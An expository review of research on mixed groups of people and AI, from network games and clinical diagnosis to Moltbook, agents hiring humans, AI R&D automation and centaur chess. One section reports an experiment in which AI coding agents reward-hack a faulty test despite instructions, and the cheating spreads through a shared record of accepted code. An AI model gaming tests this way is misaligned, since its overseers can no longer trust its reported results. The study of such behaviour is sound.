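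Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. They suggest that people might agree on a general policy allowing some deception in return for better cooperation. Such a policy would be risky in large groups, because a hidden bot may affect people who never interact with it. In the colouring game, three bots among 20 players changed how people treated their human neighbours. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, members need to know which participants are machines before trust is possible.

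### An AI that suggests who plays with whom

An AI can also influence a group without being a member of it, by changing who meets whom. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues tested this in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), with groups of 16 people who played 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a player could cooperate, by paying 0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.10, or defect, by paying nothing. Someone with four cooperating neighbours would earn 0.40 by defecting and 0.20 by cooperating. If everyone defected, nobody would earn anything.

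After each round, a "social planner" suggested making or breaking links between players, who could accept or refuse. McKee and colleagues trained an AI planner by trial and error on simulated players modelled on real people's behaviour. They compared it with three alternatives. Cooperation started at 69.5% on average.

| How the network changed | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
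| No changes | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random suggestions | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that separates defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| AI planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The separating rule follows the approach of the 2020 bots. That approach raised cooperation in the 2020 experiment but did not prevent a decline in this one. The results of network experiments can evidently depend on details such as the size of the payments or who proposes the links.

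The AI planner had learned a more lenient policy toward defectors. It broke links between defectors but kept each defector connected to a few cooperators, while the cooperators formed a large, well-connected core. Early in the game it often suggested new links between cooperators and defectors, and later it did more to protect the cooperators. Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so fear of losing money cannot explain why people kept cooperating. McKee and colleagues think a sense of fairness or a wish to conform probably played a part.

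The researchers then wrote the strategy down as a simple table of probabilities for a planner to follow. For instance, the planner would suggest breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, this planner did as well as the AI. Connecting people as densely as possible, regardless of their behaviour, made cooperation collapse. The AI was useful for discovering the strategy but wasn't needed to carry it out, and a community could read the table before deciding whether to adopt it.

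Players could refuse any link, but they did not choose the planner's goal. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that an AI governing a group's connections can shift the whole group more than any member could, so a badly chosen goal would harm everyone at once. The planner in this experiment aimed for cooperation. One that aimed to keep people online for longer could use the same power over their connections, and people who judged its suggestions one at a time might not notice.

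### Diagnoses from doctors and language models

When a person sees an AI's answer and then decides whether to follow it, the override condition makes it hard to do better than the AI alone. Pooling avoids that decision by having a computer combine answers that people and AIs gave separately. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 2,133 written medical cases. Doctors had already given 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases on an online platform. Five language models then produced their own lists without seeing the doctors' lists, and a computer combined them all.

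Each diagnosis on a list earned points equal to the weight of its source divided by its rank, so second place earned half as much as first. More accurate sources had larger weights. Suppose a doctor and two models have a weight of 1 each, and each puts a different wrong diagnosis first and the right one second. Each wrong diagnosis earns 1 point and the right one earns ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5, so the group gets the case right even though each member alone gets it wrong. This works when members make different mistakes but list the same right diagnosis. If all three had put the same wrong diagnosis first, it would have earned 3 points and won.

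Pooling diagnoses was already known to make doctors more accurate. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used cases from the same platform and found that even two doctors' combined lists of diagnoses were more accurate than those of individual doctors, with further gains in groups of up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed single specialists in the specialists' own fields.

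Zöller and colleagues found that mixed groups of doctors and models did better than individual doctors or models and better than groups made up only of doctors or only of models. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, yet adding a doctor to them still helped. Adding a good model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average doctor, usually improved the result slightly.

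Adding a doctor to the most accurate model helped because the doctor sometimes had the right diagnosis when the model missed it. In every 100 cases, the model left the right diagnosis off its list of five about 34 times, and an individual doctor did so about 49 times. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 17% of cases (0.34 × 0.49). Both actually missed about 24%, because some cases are hard for everyone. The doctor still had the answer in about 10 of the 34 cases the model missed, so at least one of them listed it in about 76 cases, compared with 66 for the model alone. Pooling the two lists can't always pick out the right answer, so 76% is an upper limit on the pair's accuracy.

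These models date from around early 2024. Newer ones presumably miss fewer cases, and the value of adding a doctor depends on whether doctors can diagnose the cases the models still miss. Written cases also leave out the physical examination, where a doctor may notice something that is never recorded. To use this method, a hospital would have to ask doctors for their diagnosis before showing them the AI's, a step that takes time and would be tempting to skip.

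### Keeping a group's ideas different

Pooling relies on differences that already exist, but a group doing creative work also has to keep producing different ideas, and AI can make that harder. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes Doshi and Hauser's (2024) study of creative writing, in which AI help made individual work better, giving each writer a good reason to use it, but made the work as a whole less varied.

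Li and colleagues used a guessing game to study how groups search for ideas. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess they received a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses. Each round usually had a new player, who saw the best guess so far. The researchers ran 200 games in each of three conditions: people only, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash only, and a random mix of the two. They did not tell people that some guesses might come from an AI.

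The mixed groups did best, with an average top score per round of 88, compared with 65 for the AI alone. The all-human groups came in between and caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds, so mixing mainly made the search faster. The AI did worse because it nearly always stayed close to the best guess so far, even if that guess was poor. People were more willing to move away from a poor guess. In one game with "compass" as the target, the AI kept guessing musical instruments. In an average AI-only game, 37% of the words were different, compared with 58% in mixed games.

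People in mixed groups scored about the same as people in all-human groups, while the AI scored much higher than it did among copies of itself. So the people mostly helped the AI get out of dead ends. Making the AI more random did not help, and neither did showing it every earlier guess. Combining Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the score to 73, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from mixing any two kinds of player. Adding people raised the score more.

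A word game is much simpler than writing or science, and a stronger model might not keep guessing musical instruments. More diversity is not always better. People who played all ten rounds alone used the most varied words, 86% of them different, but scored lower than people who built on each other's guesses.

Both Li and Hemmatian describe a creative-writing study by Shiiku and colleagues (2025). AI-only groups began with better and more varied work but became repetitive over time. Mixed groups started lower but improved, and they stayed varied the longest. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest that people supplied novelty while the AI supplied continuity.

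*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger workplace trial with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned them to develop ideas for real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but with AI both groups produced balanced proposals.

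That clearly helps someone who has no colleague to ask. But a company that collects proposals from many people might lose variety. If specialists from two departments hand in similar balanced plans, their manager has fewer different options to compare, much as readers did in the writing study. A trial would have to judge the proposals as a set as well as individually to find out whether the company gains overall.

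### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Groups of only AI agents are a useful comparison because they show what can happen without any people. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to trick the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

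Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The model was the same in both cases, so testing a single agent would have missed nearly all the cheating.

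Part of the reason seems to be that agents treated acceptance as permission. Merely telling lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But a cheat also shows other agents how to pass the test. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

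Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated once the record showed that it had. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds if honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% if they posted warnings.

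The spread of cheating had limits. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed a great deal, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with one faulty test.

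No people took part, so nobody knows whether cheating would spread in the same way through mixed groups. A programmer might recognise a cheat, delete it before other agents copied it, and correct the faulty test. But a programmer who approved code without reading it would mark cheats as accepted, and cheats spread most when marked that way. People might also copy cheats from the agents. An experiment could have people do some of the reviewing and vary how much time they have for each program.

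### Why more AI can help and then hurt

In a July 2026 synthesis, Hemmatian and colleagues compared research on human groups, AI groups and mixed groups to see which findings carry over. They are most confident that connections which quickly spread the best current answer help a group with easy problems but make it settle too soon on hard ones. This happens in groups of people and groups of AI agents, and they expect it in mixed groups as well.

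| Finding | People only | AI only | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast connections end the search too early on hard problems | Yes | Yes | Probably, and more so with an AI at the centre |
| Each extra member adds less | Yes | Yes | Yes, and people's time for checking sets a further limit |
| Members give up good answers to agree with others | Yes | Yes | Yes; a member assigned to disagree may help |
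| Ideas become more alike over time | Yes | Yes, faster | Yes, but most slowly in the study by Shiiku and colleagues |

Many of the entries for mixed groups are predictions. Hemmatian and colleagues label several of them conjectures, and warn that most experiments on mixed groups have been small and short.

They also propose that the share of AI in a group has an inverted-U effect, so that performance first rises and then falls as AI replaces or outnumbers people. Shared errors are enough to produce such a curve. Suppose five people each estimate a quantity with an average squared error of 1, and their errors are independent. The group then adds m copies of an AI that is as accurate as one person but always makes the same error as its copies. If everyone's estimate counts equally, the group's average squared error is

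(5 + m²) / (5 + m)²

With no AI, the error is 0.20. One copy lowers it to 0.17 because the AI adds a new and independent opinion. Two copies give 0.18, five give 0.30 and ten give 0.47, because the AI's one opinion gets more and more weight relative to the five human ones. With a more accurate AI, the best number of copies is higher, but adding more than that still makes the estimate worse. Counting all the copies as a single source would prevent this.

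Limits on how much people can check can produce the same curve. If a person can properly check 40 pieces of work a day and each agent produces ten, four agents keep that person fully occupied. With twelve agents, 80 pieces a day go unchecked, and if 5% of those are wrong, four errors get through. The group still produces three times as much work as it did with four agents, so whether it is worse off depends on how much harm each error does. Hemmatian and colleagues add that AI agents can agree among themselves before people have time to explore alternatives, and that trust and shared understanding decline when people are in the minority.

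The experiments support the two ends of the curve better than its shape. Three simple bots among 20 players made a human group faster, and in the word game a roughly even mix of people and AI did better than either alone. But the word game tested only one mix. Its players also took turns without knowing who had gone before them, so a loss of trust could not have affected the result. The best share of AI probably depends on the task and on how good the AI is, so a ratio that worked in one of these experiments could be wrong for a hospital or a software company.

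## Observations of mixed systems in use

Most of the group experiments lasted minutes and had a few dollars at stake. Markets, encyclopedias and social networks have combined people and machines for many years, sometimes with billions of dollars at stake, so their records include rare disasters and slow changes that short experiments would miss. But nobody can rerun a stock market crash without the trading algorithms, the way Shirado and Christakis could run their colouring game without bots. Yasseri and colleagues treat such records as evidence of how people behave in natural settings, and look to experiments to identify causes. Observers also often can't tell which participants are machines.

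### Trading algorithms and the flash crash

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell large volumes very quickly, to profit from small pricing errors before they disappear. The programs first appeared in the mid-1990s and now dominate many markets. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, they usually help markets by offering both to buy and to sell, which makes trading cheaper, and by trading against temporary price errors, which reduces short-term swings. However, most react to the same public information in similar ways, so their trades are more alike than those of human traders.

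Suppose each of n traders either buys or sells one share, with equal probability, and any two traders' choices have a correlation of ρ. The typical gap between purchases and sales (its standard deviation) is then

√(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

The typical gap is 10 shares for 100 independent traders and about 55 if ρ is 0.3. The market then has to absorb an imbalance more than five times as large, even though nobody is trading more.

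The best-known failure of such a market is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Two US regulators reconstructed it that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

1. At 2:32 pm, on an already nervous day, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
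2. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so at about 2:41 they began to sell too, and within four minutes the price fell by about 3%.
3. With few other buyers around, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster.
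4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.
5. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading in individual shares because prices were moving so strangely. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000 before most prices returned to normal at around 3 pm.

The selling program sold more when trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute was about 900. If traders then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 50,000, the target rose to 4,500, although no new buyer had arrived.

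No person could have understood the problem and stepped in within those 14 seconds. A computer intervened successfully by applying a rule that people had written in advance. Tsvetkova and colleagues also mention the remedy of processing trades in batches at slower intervals, so that speed matters less.

The cause of the crash is still in dispute. Tsvetkova and colleagues accept the view that high-frequency algorithms made it worse but did not cause it. The exchange objected to the regulators' emphasis on the selling program. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose software had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Records accurate to a fraction of a second can show the order of events, but not what would have happened if one participant had stayed out.

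### Did Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

On Wikipedia it is much easier to tell which accounts are machines, because bot owners have to register their bots, get approval and label them. The bots, most of which follow simple rules, do tasks such as fixing links, sorting articles into categories and removing vandalism. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that there are far fewer bots than human editors, but that the bots make a disproportionate share of the edits.

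In 2017 Tsvetkova, Yasseri and two co-authors published *Even Good Bots Fight*, a study of ten years of Wikipedia edits. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times, while the average person undid other people's edits three times. Some of these exchanges went on for years, and journalists wrote about bot wars.

Later that year Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that most of what the bots had been doing was routine maintenance. Suppose the page "UK" redirects readers to "Britain", and an editor renames "Britain" as "United Kingdom". A bot updates the redirect. If another editor reverses the renaming a year later, a second bot changes the redirect back. In the data, the second bot has undone the first one's work, but both bots worked as intended and only the editors disagreed.

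Tsvetkova and colleagues (2024) adopt this reading in their review, describing the reverts as mostly productive maintenance or as a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. Yasseri and colleagues (2026) still use Wikipedia's bots to illustrate how software agents "may even develop persistent conflicts". Yasseri is an author of the original study and of both reviews. The maintenance explanation is better supported, because it comes from examining the edits as well as counting them.

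Wikipedia also provided something close to an experiment when ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism within seconds, went offline at random times. Vandalism then stayed up longer but was still eventually removed. Tsvetkova and colleagues credit the variety of the site's other defences, which included people with semi-automated tools, people editing by hand and several older scripts. The trading firms of 2010 had no such variety, and many withdrew at the same moment for the same reason.

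When a policing bot annoys Wikipedia's editors, they mostly argue about the rule it enforces. They treat the bot as an extension of its owner and blame the owner for what it does.

### Bots that spread posts on social media

Many bots on Twitter (now X) pretend to be people. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite estimates that 9–15% of users are bots, but warn that detection has limits. An account can be partly automated and partly run by a person, or belong to a person whose password someone has stolen.

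Even a good detector gives misleading results when most accounts are human. Suppose 12 of every 100 accounts are bots, and a detector classifies 90% of bots and 90% of people correctly. It will flag about 11 bots and 9 people, so nearly half of its flags will be wrong, and a researcher who counts them will conclude that 20% of accounts are bots instead of 12%. Most published estimates also date from before current chatbots, which write much more convincing posts than earlier bots did.

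The bots are peripheral to the conversation. In one dataset that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite, 76% of interactions were between people, 19% were bots addressing people, 3% were people addressing bots and 2% were between bots. The bots' influence is mostly indirect. They repost material soon after it appears and mention well-connected users, some of whom pass it on to real followers. Reposts also make a post look popular, which can lead the site's recommendation system to show it to more people. Simulations suggest that a mild bot can spread a message further than a pushy one, because it doesn't drive away its followers.

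False news spreads through bots only with people's participation, whereas in the flash crash people were too slow to take part. Bots linked about equally to true and false stories from unreliable sites, but people preferred the false ones. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore hold people ultimately responsible for the spread of false news. They also conclude that bots increased polarisation around the 2016 American election, the Brexit referendum and the 2017 Catalan referendum. There are records of bots promoting inflammatory posts, often to only one side. It is harder to know how polarised opinions would have been without them, since bots become more active when an event is already controversial.

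### Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents could post and people could only watch. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and post if it has something to add. Within days, news outlets around the world were reporting on the agents' posts about their own consciousness, their manifestos against humanity and their lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism. Many readers took the posts to be spontaneous AI behaviour.

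Researchers at the security company Wiz soon got into Moltbook's database through an unprotected connection. In *Hacking Moltbook*, they report that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check that an agent was an AI, and a person could post as one with a simple web request. The researchers also altered a live post to prove that any outsider could. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database supports this claim about who owned the agents, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts, since owners may have left their agents to run by themselves.

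Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out who was acting from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. Li calculated for each agent

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, 1 hour, 12 hours and 2.5 hours have the same average but a coefficient above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

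| Li's classification | Agents | Share of all 55,932 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 2.7% |
| Unclear | 2,941 | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 9.6% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | 82.4% |

Li's figures of 15.3% autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced leave out the agents in the last row, which posted too little to be classified. Even for the remaining agents, nobody has checked the method against cases where the answer is known. The method treats irregular posting as a sign of human influence, but an agent may also post irregularly because its computer keeps crashing. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement were no more common among irregular agents than among regular ones.

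Li's main evidence for the method is a shutdown of about 44 hours that followed the security breach, when the site cancelled every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that irregular agents came back first, presumably because people were attending to them. But Li also reports that regular agents made up an unusually large share in the days after the restart, and says this is because they "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged". These explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is weak evidence for the method.

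Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the dataset, nearly all on a single day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart, which suggests coordinated scripts. Li also found that none of the first posts on six viral topics came from an agent that was clearly running on a schedule. The first post about Crustafarianism came from an agent that posted irregularly, so a person was probably involved.

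Other researchers made very different assumptions about the same site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users, whereas *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) acknowledges that its author could not verify this. The number of agents is also uncertain. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows the homepage advertising more than 2.8 million agents, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

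Garcia and colleagues also found patterns familiar from human websites, such as a few posts getting most of the attention and interest fading with time. These patterns don't help to identify who was acting because, as *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* points out, large-scale patterns like these can appear in many sorts of network.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents hardly ever argued or returned each other's attention. Li found that only about 1% of connections between agents went both ways, compared with 20–30% in human networks. The 1% figure may be too low, because Li had the text of only 11.6% of comments and could easily have missed replies, but both studies found that reciprocity was rare.

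Control over an agent was divided even when nobody told it what to post. Its owner wrote files describing its beliefs, personality and habits, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agent to a programmable persona. The site also supplied instructions. According to *Form Without Function*, agents largely ignored the site's suggestions but changed their behaviour overnight when it imposed firm limits. Other habits, such as flattery and a uniform vocabulary, persisted through every change of instructions and probably came from the language models. An owner, the site and an AI company could therefore each have shaped a post that readers took for the agent's own idea.

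### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do things that need a body. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists tasks such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting, tasting a food product and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. The site's server records how each poster connected. People, or programs controlling a browser, posted 204 of the jobs through the ordinary web page. The other 99 (32.7%) came through connections meant for software, including one designed for AI agents.

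The share of jobs posted through software connections does not measure the share posted by AI agents, because a person can write a script that uses the connection and an agent can fill in the web page. An account called "Cursor Agent" posted parts of a larger task, which looks like the work of a coding agent, but Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a person behind it. Of the 303 posts, 300 carried the site's label "human", including all 99 that came through software connections. Workers therefore had no reliable way to know what kind of employer was offering a job.

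It is also unclear how much work anyone did. The 303 posts attracted 50,953 applications, but only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. One researcher followed an Instagram page as a post requested and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. The evidence that people wanted the work is much stronger than the evidence that AI agents were employing them.

About one post in six raised security concerns. These included requests to create accounts, impersonate someone or get past a login check. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that agents could commit physical crimes through hired workers who see only their own small task. For example, someone paid to photograph the back door of a building can't tell whether the client is planning a delivery or a burglary. Mehta and Deshkumar most clearly document a more familiar kind of abuse, in which the software makes it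 easier for a person to recruit many helpers at once for something dishonest.

### How much of an AI company's work is done by AI?

AI companies are mixed groups with unusually good records of who did what, because their agents work through the companies' own systems. But outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, public evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

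Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

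Google DeepMind and Anthropic measured different things, so their figures don't show that AI does 12% of the work at the first (100 minus 88) and 26% at the second. Suppose an agent proposes an experiment, makes 20 changes to the code and analyses the results, while a researcher corrects a detail in each change. Anthropic's raters might well decide that AI led the project, but by Google's measure all 20 changes needed a person.

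The measures also use different units. A count of code changes gives a one-line fix the same weight as a new training method, and it leaves out work that changes no code, such as choosing a question or interpreting a result, which can be the most important part of research. Anthropic's measure covers more of the work but relies on a model's judgement of who led it. If the company used a newer model for the August ratings than for the February ones, the change of rater could explain part of the rise, though hardly all of it.

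The share of code that AI writes is a separate measure, and it is much higher than either figure. Anthropic put it above 90% for September in a securities filing. A company can have AI write nearly all of its code while people still decide most of what to build. A common measure would make companies easier to compare, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests several, including how researchers divide their time.

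How much AI contributes to a company's work also differs from how much it speeds that work up. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes a November interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI has become important to the lab's progress without yet making it faster than the earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have used looser language in the interview than the company would use in a safety report.

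METR, an outside evaluator, has examined AI development inside Anthropic. Its main result, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check most of METR's reasons.

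## The historical record and why it is hard to extrapolate

Chess is the best-documented case of a hybrid whose machine half kept improving. People have played serious chess in partnership with computers since 1998, and in that time computers went from roughly matching the world champion to playing far better than any person. Anyone can replay the games, whereas outsiders cannot check most of what AI companies report about their own mixed groups of people and AI.

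### From León to the freestyle tournaments

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered how people and computers would play as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that the aim was the highest level of chess ever played. He tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, in a six-game match against Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the program Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the program may have helped the weaker player more, as AI has often done in workplaces. León hosted similar events until 2002, but no computer played alone in them, so they could not show synergy.

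In "freestyle" chess, an entrant can be any mix of people and computers, or a computer alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments, called PAL/CSS, between 2005 and 2008. In the first, strong players with ordinary laptops outplayed the chess supercomputer Hydra, and two American amateurs with three computers won. The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer alone. More remarkably, he wrote, it also beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

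Many people have applied this lesson elsewhere. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) extended it to work in general, and *Weak Human, Strong Force* (War on the Rocks, 2022) extended it to military AI. One tournament is weak evidence for such broad conclusions, because someone had to win and it is easy to find something special about the winner's method afterwards.

The second tournament, in April 2006, went differently. According to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006), a team running Hydra came first, Vasik Rajlich with his own program Rybka came second, and Rybka without help came third in a field of about 150. How much a person could add depended partly on the time available, so the organisers then planned to lengthen the games from 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds.

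*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) concludes, with reservations, that the results across all eight tournaments favoured centaurs. Their lead was larger in round-robin play than when they learned their next opponent at short notice, because a round robin let them prepare for particular opponents.

### How good were the centaurs' moves?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, a strong chess program from 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005–2008 and each covering at least 100 moves. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have taken about half of the top places.

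Freestyle players chose Stockfish's preferred move more often. They took 8 of the top 10 places on this measure, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But they took just under half of the top places for average error, which measures how much worse a player's moves were than Stockfish's choices.

A player can match Stockfish's moves more often than another player and still have a larger average error. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 60 of 100 moves and loses 0.1 of a pawn on each of the other 40, or 4 pawns in total. An engine that matches on 55 moves and loses 0.08 of a pawn on each of the other 45 loses 3.6 pawns. Average error is closer to what decides games, because a player loses nothing by choosing a different but equally good move.

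The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the centaurs. The best computer results for average error came from test matches in which engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. Regan's earlier study had a bias in the centaurs' favor, because it used Rybka to judge moves and many of the teams had used Rybka to choose them. He replaced Rybka as the judge to reduce this bias. His results are compatible with a small advantage for centaurs in those years, but they don't establish one.

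### Centaurs against engines in 2014 and 2017

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 came closer to a direct test. Thirty invited players each met all the others once, and before every round they chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel, the tournament director, reported that centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines alone.

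That gave the centaurs about 56% of the points. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap at least that large would appear in about 7% of such series. Centaurs had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% if they had played each colour equally often. That score corresponds to a lead of about 30 points in chess ratings, where a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 75%.

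Better hardware could cancel that lead. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on unusually powerful computers, and it won 4 games against centaurs, drew 22 and lost 4. Centaurs won 20 games and lost 9 against all the other engines. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that a centaur team led by Anson Williams of England won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games.

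People also lost points that their engines would have kept. In one game that Nickel analyses, a player missed a winning attack because he trusted engines that rated it as a draw. His opponent, running a different engine, saw the danger while waiting for the move. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) lists games that ended differently because somebody entered the wrong move. One player dropped the queen on the square next to the piece it was supposed to capture.

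By 2017 the centaurs' lead had almost disappeared. In the Ultimate Challenge, an online tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine called Zor came first and the best centaur came third. Only about a third of the early entrants were centaurs, compared with more than four fifths of the field in 2014. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, which Molina posted during the event under his playing name, Ozymandias, lists Zor with 11.5 points after 20 rounds and three of the centaurs with 11 each. About 89% of games were draws. Even with so many draws, luck typically shifts a player's total over 20 games by about 0.7 points, so a lead of half a point means very little. Molina also found eight games in which the official records had confused centaurs with engines.

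Afterwards Ozymandias wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that centaurs were still better than engines, but by so little that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength". Thomas Zipproth, who made one of the opening books (stored moves for the start of a game), added that most wins came from errors in these books or from playing weak opponents. He warned that with so few other wins, mouse slips and lost connections could matter more than differences between engines.

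### Did the human contribution vanish or move?

One reading of this record is that people stopped being useful. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov* (February 2010), Chow already thought that the amount a person could contribute "keeps shrinking". The results of 2014 and 2017 fit that trend.

On the other reading, the human contribution moved from choosing moves to preparing for games and managing engines. In 2014, 20 of the centaurs' 24 wins against engines came with White, which gives a player more influence over the opening. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how that year's runner-up collected games by people, engines and centaurs, and used two computers to tune his opening book. When he saw an automatic engine lose with the French Defence, he prepared for it to play the same way against him.

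Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, favour the second reading. They cite Krakowski and colleagues, who compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments. Ordinary chess skill predicted success as a centaur poorly, and skill at choosing, tuning and directing engines seemed to matter more. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a moving boundary between tasks where a person still improves on the machine and tasks where the machine does at least as well alone.

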